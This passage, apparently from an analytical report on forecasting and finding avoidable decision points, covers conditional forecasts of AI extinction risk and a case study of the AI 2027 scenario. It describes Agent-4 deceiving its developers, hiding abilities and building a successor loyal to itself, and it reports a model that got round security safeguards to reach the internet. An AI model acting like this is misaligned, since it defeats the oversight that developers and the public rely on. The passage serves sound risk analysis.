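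The dual approach can still improve a judgement about avoidability, because an action may work in one setting and fail in another. Suppose a safety agreement between AI companies would cut the risk of a disaster from 0.10 to 0.04 in a period of international cooperation, but only from 0.30 to 0.28 in a period of intense rivalry. If the two settings are equally likely, the agreement reduces the risk from 0.20 to 0.16. If rivalry has a probability of 0.8, it reduces the risk only from 0.26 to about 0.23. An analyst who considered only the cooperative setting would greatly overestimate the agreement's value.

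### How well people recognise important events at the time

All these methods assume that someone can pick out the decisions that matter while they are still open. The philosopher Arthur Danto doubted this. He imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything that has happened up to the present. He argued that even this chronicler could not know which events future historians would find significant, because that depends on what happens next.

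In *Predicting history* (2019), Risi, Sharma and three colleagues tested Danto's idea on 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its embassies exchanged between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of them, or 0.09%, for the official record of American foreign policy. The researchers used that choice as their measure of which cables had proved historically important.

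To estimate how important each cable had seemed at the time, they combined 22 pieces of information attached to it, such as its secrecy, its urgency and whether it was meant for the president or secretary of state. They also built a rough version of Danto's chronicler, a machine-learning model that also used the text of the cables. They trained it on the historians' choices for 1973 to 1978 and used it to predict those for 1979. For both methods, they chose the cut-off that best balanced false alarms and misses. The table shows the results for 1979, from which the historians chose 168 of about 322,000 cables.

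| | Cables picked out | Correct | False alarms | Important cables missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance at the time | 770 | 17 | 753 | 151 |
| Machine-learning model | 200 | 27 | 173 | 141 |

Only about 2% of the cables that seemed most important at the time ended up in the official record, and they made up 10% of the historians' choices. This is still about 42 times better than picking cables at random. Eight of the ten cables with the highest scores for the whole period concerned major events such as the Iranian revolution. The model was right about 13.5% of the time and found 16% of the important cables.

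Some of the model's 173 false alarms were reasonable choices, because 83 were about the same subjects as cables it had picked correctly, and the historians may have wanted only one or two examples of each. The misses are more worrying. The model gave one of its lowest scores to an unclassified administrative cable about a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. Historians now see the cable as part of an important change in gay rights.

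This is an indirect test of whether people can recognise decision points. Diplomats marked cables as urgent or secret so that colleagues would handle them properly, not to predict what historians would think. Two historians who knew the period decided how much weight to give each marking, and other weights might have done better. An event can also be historically important without being avoidable. Even so, the results are a reason to examine routine decisions about staffing, procurement or technical standards as well as those that everyone involved considers momentous.

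Rare turning points are hard to find in a large collection of decisions. Suppose 10 of 10,000 current decisions are real turning points, and a method detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will find 9 turning points and raise about 500 false alarms. A quick search can therefore only produce a list of candidates, which analysts must examine one at a time.

### Recording a judgement so that others can check it

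Vague judgements are easy to defend later. Historians often guess what missing documents would show, and *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes that they write down these guesses before seeing the evidence, with their reasons and their degree of confidence. They could do this in an article, in a report published before they visit the archive, or in a tournament whose organisers already have the documents. Scholars who disagree could also settle in advance which findings would support each side.

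These guesses concern what really happened, so new evidence can prove them right or wrong. Counterfactuals are harder to check, but a judgement that an outcome is still avoidable contains several factual claims, which a useful record would list separately. In the example below, an imagined observer inside the British government on 26 May 1940 wants the war to end that year. The probabilities are invented.

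| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome and date | Britain and Germany are still at war on 31 December 1940 |
| Actor | The War Cabinet |
| Action | Ask Mussolini to find out Hitler's peace terms |
| Evidence that the option is live | The foreign secretary has drafted an approach, Chamberlain supports it and Churchill does not object |
| Other routes to the outcome | Mussolini refuses, Hitler's terms are too harsh, or the Cabinet rejects them |
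| Probability of the outcome without the action | 0.95 |
| Probability with the action | 0.91 |
| Expected closing date | 15 June 1940 |
| Sign that the option has closed | Italy enters the war, or the Cabinet refuses the French request for an approach |

The observer can check the predicted closing date first. The Cabinet refused on 28 May, 18 days earlier than the observer had predicted. The observer might learn from this that the Cabinet's willingness set an earlier deadline than Italy's neutrality did. The evidence that the option was live takes longer to check. An outsider in 1940 could have recorded a 20% chance that ministers were discussing an approach, and historians could have compared this estimate with the minutes once the archive opened.

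Only one of the two probabilities can be checked against what happened. The Cabinet did not approach Mussolini and the war continued, so the observer's 0.95 gets a good Brier score of 0.0025, while the 0.91 gets no score. One result is weak evidence of accuracy, but an analyst who keeps many records can check them together. If the analyst gives a probability of 0.30 to each of 100 outcomes in cases where nobody acts, about 30 of them should happen.

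Comparing cases in which people acted with cases in which they didn't would not measure how much the actions helped, because governments may act mainly when the danger is greatest. The drop from 0.95 to 0.91 therefore remains a judgement, and the record should include the reasoning behind it so that others can challenge each step.

Analysts will need to revise their records as evidence arrives. They should date each revision and keep the old version, because people who favour an action have a reason to keep moving its deadline. If an analyst has named in advance a sign that an option has closed, and that sign appears, the analyst has to mark the option closed or explain publicly why the sign was wrong.

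## Ranking possible turning points with conditional forecasts

Few analysts have time to keep a full record for every open decision, so they need a way to choose which to examine first. They can estimate how much each possible turning point would change forecasts of later events. This requires conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another does or does not happen. Researchers have tried this approach on past events in US-China relations and on future events in the development of AI.

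### Turning points in US-China relations

Many American experts think relations with China would be better if the United States had made different decisions. Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, ran a pilot study of such claims. They could not learn what would have happened, so they estimated how much a different past would change experts' views of the present and future.

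They interviewed 15 experts, read the work of many more, and sorted American opinion into four schools of thought. The schools differ on whether China's intentions are aggressive and on whether its capabilities are strong. Scoblic and colleagues then estimated the probabilities each school would give to five possible futures:

- China lashes out militarily within ten years.
- China's military strength equals that of the United States.
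- China gains a large technological lead.
- China has unexpected economic problems.
- The two countries cooperate to their mutual benefit.

Each of the four schools assigns a baseline probability to each of the five futures, making 20 in total. For example, the school most worried about both intentions and capabilities gives China a 70% chance of matching American military strength, while the least worried school gives it 10%.

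Next, they imagined four changes to American policy: pressing Taiwan harder to prepare its defences, taking a firmer line in the dispute over the Scarborough Shoal in the South China Sea, staying in the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement, and not invading Afghanistan and Iraq. They then re-estimated all 20 probabilities for each change, which added 80 estimates.

The four changes hardly moved the forecasts, and none made a likely event unlikely. Even in the most worried school, which strongly favours arming Taiwan, better Taiwanese preparation lowered the estimated probability that China would lash out only from 39% to 32%. Scoblic and colleagues suggest that experts may be arguing about "red herring hinges", events that look like turning points but are not.

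Scoblic and colleagues estimated all of these probabilities themselves from interviews and published work, rather than getting them from the experts. They acknowledge that they may have misread some of the experts, and they recommend working more closely with each school in future.

The model also makes large changes in the forecasts unlikely, because a different past can affect them only through beliefs about China's intentions and capabilities. Suppose a school gives a 45% chance of an attack if China is aggressive and 15% if it isn't. If the school is 80% sure that China is aggressive, its forecast is 39%. For the forecast to drop to 32%, that confidence would have to fall to 57%. Yet a well-defended Taiwan might deter an attack even if China's aims and forces stayed the same. The model seems to leave out this direct effect, so it may understate how much Taiwan's defences matter.

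A change of seven percentage points may also matter. A policy that cut the risk of a war over Taiwan from 39% to 32% would prevent about one in six such wars, and many governments would consider that substantial.

### Conditional trees for AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, has used conditional forecasts to look for early signs of an AI catastrophe. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the work, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023. A conditional tree is a diagram of possible events, each of which makes a final outcome more or less likely. The outcome here was human extinction caused by AI, defined as the world's population falling below 5,000 by 2100 with AI as a proximate cause.

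The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviews usually followed these steps:

1. Estimate the probability of extinction from AI by 2100.
2. Think of events that could happen by an early date, usually 2030, and would raise that estimate a lot.
3. Choose the best one and give a new estimate on the assumption that it has happened.
4. Repeat for two later dates, such as 2050 and 2070.

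Interviewees had to judge each event at least 10% likely. This floor was meant to exclude alarming events that almost certainly won't happen. But interviewees could judge a later event on the assumption that an earlier one had occurred, so two events that each just met the floor could have only a 1% chance of both happening.

The team turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, then about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. Eleven experts worried about AI also answered some of the shortlisted questions.

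### Calculating the value of information

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which is how far a forecaster expects the answer to one question to move their forecast on another. Write O for the outcome and X for the earlier event. Then

VOI = P(X) × D(P(O | X), P(O)) + P(not X) × D(P(O | not X), P(O)).

D measures the distance between a new probability q and an old one p:

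D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the forecast does not move.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of a disaster at 0.10. A certain warning sign has a probability of 0.20 and would raise the risk to 0.30. For the forecasts to be consistent, the risk without the sign has to be 0.05, since 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.10. D is then about 0.154 if the sign appears and 0.017 if it doesn't, so

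VOI = 0.20 × 0.154 + 0.80 × 0.017 ≈ 0.044.

The most informative possible question is whether the disaster itself will happen, which has a value of 0.325 in this case. The warning sign has about 14% of that value. McCaslin and colleagues report the percentage because forecasters who start out nearly certain have less to learn.

Suppose another sign would raise the risk to 0.80 but has a probability of only 0.01. That sign provides about 4% of the maximum, so the first sign is more useful to watch for, even though the second would be far more alarming.

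### What the forecasters found informative

The table shows results for six of the questions. "Multiplier" is the average factor by which a group's estimates of extinction risk would change if the event happened, and "value" is the average percentage of the maximum value of information. The superforecasters' initial estimates of extinction risk averaged 0.25%, and the experts' averaged 16.8%.

| Event | Superforecasters: chance | Multiplier | Value | Experts: chance | Multiplier | Value |
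|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the response is ineffective | 6% | 23 | 6.3% | Not asked | | |
| AI shuts many people out of voting, travel, banking, housing or the internet by 2030 | 16% | 13 | 3.6% | 37% | 1.9 | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 33% | 2.5 | 1.7% | 17% | 1.2 | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system for seeking power by 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.6% | 54% | 1.4 | 3.0% |
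| A top company's AI system behaves deceptively by 2030 | 32% | 3.2 | 1.0% | 66% | 1.1 | 0.9% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned by 2070 | 34% | 0.8 | 0.4% | 46% | 1.5 | 14.7% |

"Aligned" here means that the system does well on tests of whether it behaves as its developers intend, and that safety researchers trust it. The two groups drew opposite conclusions from the absence of such a system. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence as a sign that nobody had built a very capable AI, which would be reassuring.

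They then compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Among those resolving later, theirs were eleven times as informative, but the evidence for a difference was weaker (p = 0.10).

The ninefold figure is a generous estimate of what the interviews added. Most of the 13 questions had already done well in a first round of forecasts, some of them made by the same superforecasters, while the platform questions were chosen mainly for popularity. People often forecast on a question because they care about the answer rather than because it helps predict something else. A fairer test would have shortlisted both sets of questions in the same way.

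With eight forecasters, one person can also decide a ranking. The question about AI shutting people out of voting or banking ranked first among superforecasters for 2030 mainly because one of them thought it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The others, on average, would barely have changed their estimates. No question was significantly more informative than another within either group.

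There is little evidence that anyone can forecast accurately decades ahead, or that conditional forecasts are accurate even over shorter periods. Some forecasters at first gave inconsistent probabilities, such as a higher one for "the event happens and AI causes extinction" than for "AI causes extinction". All the experts in the survey were worried about AI and all the superforecasters were sceptical, so it is hard to tell whether differences between the two groups came from their training or their opinions.

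### What has happened since

Most of the questions resolve in 2030 or later. The earliest comes due in 2026 and concerns AI systems that help to develop AI or expand their own capabilities. It resolves "yes" if at least two of these are true:

- Respected journals have published three review articles written solely by AI.
- Three apps written solely by AI are in commercial use.
- Over 70% of the authors of the most cited mechanical engineering articles of 2025 say they could not do their current research without AI.

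The last condition depends on somebody running the survey.

The answer to the question about deception already appears to be "yes". The question resolves "yes" if a top company publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively, and leading companies have since published such reports. It would also resolve "yes" if an AI system deceived its developers and caused serious damage, which would be a much worse event. A forecaster who had the worse case in mind should not triple their estimate of extinction risk because of these reports alone.

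The superforecasters' estimates have also changed. When seven of them returned in early 2024 to judge combinations of the most informative events, their average estimate of extinction risk had risen to 0.94%. Two people accounted for the whole increase, one going from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues say that recent events or the exercise itself may have changed their minds. Tetlock and Lebow's experiments with detailed scenarios suggest that the exercise is a plausible cause.

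Forecasting platforms now host some of the questions, and one series, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), also asks for conditional forecasts. In January 2025, 16 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 7.9% chance that AI would shut many people out of voting, banking or similar activities by 2030. In December 2025, the probability was 34% in Manifold's play-money market *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* The platforms' forecasts were closer for the shutdown of a power-seeking AI by 2050, at 70% on Metaculus in October 2024 and 66% on Manifold in May 2025. These were small crowds of different people, so the figures do not show that anyone changed their mind.

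Manifold also has a market on the conditional questions. In May 2026, it put the chance of extinction at 45% if developers shut down a power-seeking AI and 13% if they don't. Combining these with the 66% chance of a shutdown gives an overall extinction risk of about 34%. The same calculation for the question about voting and banking gives about 17%, although the two results should match. The probabilities date from different months, but one would also expect such a gap in a market with hardly any traders.

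The Forecasting Research Institute has since moved closer to questions about policy. Its *About FRI* page lists conditional policy forecasts, meant to identify the most promising policies, as part of its work. In the institute's study of biological risks from AI, for example, forecasters estimated that measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and adding safeguards to AI models could bring the risk almost back to its baseline. The institute has also surveyed a wider range of people. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compares the views of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public.

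### Why a warning sign is not a cause

An event can have a high value of information without being a decision point. Conditional trees use P(O | X), the forecast probability of outcome O on learning that X happened, but avoidability depends on P(O | do(X)), the probability of O if someone brings X about. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their trees to be causal, which is reasonable when looking for warning signs, but it would be a mistake to read the results as a ranking of what to prevent or promote.

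Warning shots show how misleading conditional forecasts can be. A warning shot is an incident that reveals a danger before that danger causes a catastrophe, such as an AI system trying to seize money or computers and failing. It is evidence that AI is hard to control, so learning of one should raise the forecast of disaster. But it may also frighten governments and companies into acting, which would lower the risk.

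In a hypothetical example, 1,000 possible futures look the same to a forecaster today. AI is hard to control in 300 of them and easy to control in the other 700.

| | Futures | Disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to control, warning shot | 200 | 60 |
| Hard to control, no warning shot | 100 | 40 |
| Easy to control, warning shot | 50 | 0 |
| Easy to control, no warning shot | 650 | 0 |

Disaster occurs in 100 of 1,000 futures, so the overall risk is 10%. A warning shot occurs in 250 of those futures, and 60 of the 250 end in disaster, so learning of one raises the forecast to 24%. Learning that there won't be one lowers it to about 5%. Someone who read these figures as causal effects would conclude that warning shots are very dangerous and try to prevent them.

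When AI is hard to control, a warning shot cuts the risk of disaster from 40% to 30%. If every future had a warning shot, 90 out of 1,000 would end in disaster (9%), compared with 120 (12%) if none had one. Warning shots therefore reduce the danger, even though seeing one should raise our estimate of it.

Nobody should cause a dangerous incident to gain that benefit. Preparing a stronger response would be better. If a plan agreed in advance cut the risk after a warning shot from 30% to 15% when AI is hard to control, the overall risk would fall from 10% to 7%.

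A reader raised this objection under the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of the study, asking why the experts seemed so sure that a warning shot would increase the risk. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that they might not expect this kind of incident to provoke a useful response. It also pointed to another of its projects, published in journal form as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), which brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried participants said their risk estimates would fall after a series of escalating warning shots that killed many people or did great damage, mostly because they expected society to respond. So a warning shot can raise or lower a forecast of the risk, depending on whether the forecaster pays more attention to the danger it reveals or to the response.

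Ranking questions by value of information can also place a good decision too low if it is unlikely to be made. Suppose a treaty would halve the risk of disaster from 10% to 5%, but has only a 1% chance of being signed. Even if the forecaster is right about the treaty's effect, asking whether governments will sign it provides only about 0.05% of the maximum value of information. The question would rank near the bottom because governments probably won't sign, even though a diplomat looking for ways to prevent the disaster would want it near the top.

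### Asking about actions instead of events

Forecasters can avoid part of the trap if the questions are about actions. Each question should name an actor, something the actor could do and a date, as these examples do.

| Question about an event | Question about an action |
|---|---|
| Will developers shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050? | If a company adopts a rule by June 2027 to shut down any model that copies itself without permission, how likely is a disaster by 2035? How likely is it if the company does not? |
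| Will AI kill a million people, with an ineffective response? | If two governments agree on an emergency plan by 2028, how likely is such an incident to lead to a worse one? How likely is it if they do not? |

A conditional forecast needs to specify more than an action, because people's reasons for acting can also affect the forecast. For example, a company may adopt a strict rule because its engineers have seen something alarming. A forecaster who learns of the rule should then worry more, even if the rule helps.

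One remedy is to specify a reason for the action that is unrelated to the danger. For example, the question writer could specify that a committee was evenly split and adopted the rule only because one opponent was ill that day. This borrows from the minimal-rewrite rule, since the illness changes the decision without changing how dangerous AI is.

Another is to ask about the hidden danger separately. Forecasters estimate how likely AI is to be hard to control, then estimate the risk with and without the action in each case. For an action a,

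P(O | do(a)) = P(hard) × P(O | a, hard) + P(easy) × P(O | a, easy).

With the invented figures for warning shots, this gives 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.09, the correct answer. The weights must be the probabilities of the two cases before anyone acts. The formula works only if nothing else affects both the action and the outcome, so a forecaster may need more than two cases.

Giving forecasters the same information as the decision-makers also helps. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that AI forecasting models read the code, training runs and research notes of leading AI companies. The models would estimate, for example, the probability of a biological disaster within 1, 3, 6 or 12 months if a company deployed a new system, and regulators could act when the estimate was too high. An outsider's forecast could be misleading because,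 if companies deploy only the systems that pass their private tests, deployment is a sign of safety. The forecast would then understate the risk of deploying a system that had failed. A forecaster who has seen the test results learns much less from the decision to deploy.

Even when a question is well worded, researchers can score both forecasts only in simulations such as the Freeciv games, so policy forecasters should also explain how they expect the action to work.

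### Joining scenarios to forecasts

Conditional trees start from experts' ideas about single events. In 2026, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, and Metaculus published a procedure that starts from whole scenarios. They call it integrated strategic forecasting, and it has five steps:

1. Agree on the issue, the period and who will use the results.
2. Write several scenarios, break each into the forces that drive it and the signals that would show it was happening, and turn the signals into forecasting questions. Keep the questions with a high value of information.
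3. Draw a map that links each question to its signal and driving force.
4. Feed the forecasts back into the scenarios as they change, and rethink the scenarios when an answer contradicts an important assumption.
5. Brief policymakers in time for their planning decisions, then repeat.

The procedure could supply the probabilities that Johnson's scenarios of nuclear war lack. One scenario involves American malware in China's military command networks. A driving force in it is how far these networks control both nuclear and conventional weapons, and a signal might be a public American promise to keep malware out of nuclear command systems. Forecasters could estimate the chance of such a promise by a given date. If the chance fell, analysts would know that this way of preventing the scenario was becoming less likely.

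The map shows why each question was asked. Without it, a forecaster may spend months on a narrow question after everyone has forgotten what the answer was supposed to show. The fifth step also helps with decision points, because a forecast is of little use to a government if it arrives after the budget has closed.

Metaculus had earlier combined scenarios and forecasts in a two-day workshop, where forecasters and specialists used both to evaluate policies for reducing AI risk. In a related RAND paper, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) argue that intelligence agencies should add forecasting to the techniques they already use, including scenario planning, rather than replace those techniques with it.

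The newer procedure is still exploratory. One likely place to test it was RAND's own forecasting programme, in which 3,433 people made about 200,000 forecasts, but that programme had closed by August 2026. RAND has kept an archive of 298 scored questions, which researchers could use to study ordinary forecasts but not to find out whether the newer procedure leads to better decisions.

Like conditional trees, it can also assign a high value of information to a signal that is only a symptom. Analysts could fix this by noting beside each signal on the map who could change the underlying driving force and what the forecast would be if they did. If nobody could change that force, the signal would still be worth watching, but it would not be a decision point.

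## A worked test on an AI scenario and on a current decision

*AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of an AI catastrophe, already contains what looks like a decision point, because its outcome depends on a committee vote. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published it in April 2025. They made the story as concrete and quantitative as they could and gave it two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". They were trying to predict accurately and did not recommend either ending.

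### The vote in AI 2027

Knowt's study notes, *AI 2027*, list the events before the split. In September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each working 50 times as fast as a human. Agent-4's goals have drifted from those OpenBrain tried to give it. Probes, tools that look for signs of deception inside a model, suggest that it is deceiving its developers and hiding some of its abilities. In October the *New York Times* publishes a leak, and executives and government officials form an oversight committee, which must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

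In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds its successor to serve Agent-4's own goals, and the AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the slowdown ending, as TBPN Digest (2025) summarises it, the government concentrates the country's computing power and brings outside overseers into OpenBrain. The company switches to models that reason in text people can read, outside researchers join the work, and people catch misalignment as it emerges. The resulting superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, answers to a committee of company leaders and officials.

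Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since moved their dates in both directions. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers was late 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought it forward to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's forecasts slightly.

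The biggest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would then rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic, a leading AI company, is progressing at about twice the historical rate, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If METR is right, AI is already speeding up research by an amount that the story reaches five months later.

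The AI Futures Project has also changed the plot. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong American rivals only one month behind, and the story departs from the original when OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. In July 2026 the group published a path it does recommend, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready.

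### Is a different vote a small change?

The writers chose the 6–4 margin, so it is evidence only of what they found plausible. Within the scenario, the vote looks like an ideal antecedent. If two members switched sides, the committee would vote 6–4 to slow down, and Capoccia and Kelemen would recognise slowing down as an option that was available, considered and narrowly defeated.

It also matters why the two members switch. If they switch because the probes produce clearer evidence against Agent-4, the antecedent changes the evidence as well as the vote. The clearer evidence would later help researchers repair the model, and we would give the vote too much credit. A cleaner antecedent keeps the evidence the same and replaces the two members with more cautious officials. This is a small change, and whoever appoints the members could make it.

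If the outcome is human extinction, whether it happens depends on the vote. But Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario as ending in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, because a small group controls the superintelligence even in the slowdown ending. If the outcome is defined as either of these, either result of the vote leads to it.

### Do the slowdown ending's assumptions fit together?

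The slowdown ending depends on at least four things going right, and the first is political. Officials who fear losing to China would agree to slow down only if they expected to stay ahead, which they do in the scenario by seizing other companies' computers. The same fear would tempt them to use the extra computing power to go faster. Officials could have both motives, but the ending requires them to keep choosing caution for months.

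If OpenBrain had dropped readable reasoning because other designs worked better, switching back would reduce capability somewhat. The extra computing power would then have to make up for that loss too.

The shutdown is the most doubtful step. In the race ending, Agent-4 is clever enough to fool its overseers while it builds a successor loyal to itself. In the slowdown ending, the same model lets people restrict it and switch it off. Both can be true if Agent-4 is brilliant at research but poor at company politics, or if the committee decides out of its sight and acts before it can respond. Either explanation removes the contradiction, but each adds an assumption with its own probability.

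Finally, researchers have to align a superintelligence during a fairly short slowdown. Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, now doubts that anyone could do this reliably. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. They might still succeed by luck, so his argument makes the ending less probable but not inconsistent.

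Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government takes the necessary steps with probability 0.7, readable models prove capable enough with probability 0.6, the shutdown works with probability 0.7 and alignment succeeds in time with probability 0.5. The probability that all four happen is then about 0.15. Suppose also that humanity has a 0.20 chance of escaping disaster if the committee votes to continue, or if it votes to slow down and any of the four fails. Voting to slow down would then cut the probability of disaster from 0.80 to 0.68. That is a worthwhile reduction, but disaster would still be more likely than not.

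### Rivals and earlier choices

A rival could bring back the original outcome by building a similar model without the precautions. How serious this threat is depends on how far behind the rival is. A commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) traces the gap through the scenario. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, but the gap shrinks to two months after spies steal an earlier model, Agent-2. The same commenter finds a real-world gap of about six months in October 2026, when a new Chinese model reached a benchmark level that an American model had first passed in April.

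With a two-month lead, OpenBrain can stop for at most two months before DeepCent catches up, unless the extra computing power widens the gap. In the later scenario, American rivals are one month behind, so it can stop for only one month. The government could restrain the American rivals, but restraining DeepCent would take either a deal or sabotage. A vote inside one company therefore works only if people outside it also act.

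Several earlier choices would have left more room:

- Better security before the theft of Agent-2 might have kept the lead at six months. OpenBrain could have done this alone, before anyone had to agree that its models were dangerous.
- Keeping the models' reasoning readable would have given the committee plainer evidence than the probes did.
- An oversight committee that already existed in September could have met as soon as the warning signs appeared. At 50 times human speed, each copy of Agent-4 does almost a year's work in a week, so every week of argument is expensive.

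Schroeder's reversed test supports the same conclusion. A safe ending needed a long lead, clear evidence and people with the power to stop, and OpenBrain could have secured all three more easily a year earlier. The vote is the last decision point in the story and one of the worst. If real events stayed five months ahead of the scenario, a similar vote would happen around May 2027.

### A six-week delay

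Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict huge quantities of text, before post-training shapes its behaviour and skills. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He adds that no incident prompted the decision. OpenAI, by contrast, had delayed training in September because one of its internal models had got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges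 AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and needed its computers for post-training anyway. The announcement can't settle this, because Anthropic would make it in either case. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees are moving from the teams that make models more capable to alignment and related projects. This is better evidence, because Anthropic would be less likely to reassign so many people for show. The outside evaluators now working inside the company could provide a stronger test if they reported what its computers were doing in December.

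Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, put the delay into its forecasting model and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is 5% to 7% of the six-week delay, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

In the model, AI progress is a loop. More computing power and better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better algorithms. The model combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency into one quantity, "effective compute", and estimates how much of it each milestone requires.

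Delaying one pretraining run hardly slows this loop, because Anthropic's research continues. During the six weeks, its researchers still improve their algorithms with the help of the best existing model, and the January run can use the improvements. They lose only the extra help the new model would have given them had it arrived six weeks earlier.

A simple calculation, not Lifland's own, shows how that loss can come to two or three days. Suppose the new model would make research 6% faster than the current one. A 42-day delay would then mean losing 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5, days of progress. If the new model would make research 50% faster, the loss would be 21 days. So a delay of this kind matters more once AI does most of the research and each new model brings a large jump in speed.

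The answer also depends on whether pretraining is the bottleneck. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think developers may already have pretrained models good enough to reach a superhuman AI researcher through post-training. If they are wrong, and nothing important can happen until the next pretraining run finishes, much more of the 42 days would remain.

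Postponing a milestone by 2.5 days barely changes the probability of reaching it by a fixed date. If the chance of arrival is 6% a month around that date, the probability falls by about half a percentage point. But avoidability concerns the probability of the disaster, which the delay could lower in other ways. A hundred people working on alignment for six weeks put in more than 11 person-years. Better security could also prevent a theft, and in *AI 2027* one theft cut OpenBrain's lead by four months. Lifland's figure measures only how much time Anthropic gained, so it leaves out what Anthropic did with that time.

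### Waiting periods for every developer

Amodei also proposes a law requiring developers who have trained a model significantly more capable than earlier ones to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor without human help or understanding. As an experiment, Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days.

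The AI Futures Project has modelled both waits, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model to do the same. The first two columns of the table show Lifland's estimates of the delays, and the third shows Gould and Bostock's.

| | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
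| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (60-day wait) |

A 14-day wait has a larger effect than a six-week delay in pretraining because it applies to every new model. Each successor arrives a little late and then has to wait too, so the delays add up. The total is less than 14 days per model because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) imagines six more generations of models before AI becomes extremely dangerous. If all research stopped during each wait, six generations would take 84 days longer, more than twice the modelled 37 days.

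Häggström finds the offer hopelessly small. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing to 50, but he now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

Amodei's own standard is also demanding. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and Gould and Bostock quote his view that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. A delay of 126 days is about a third of the shorter period.

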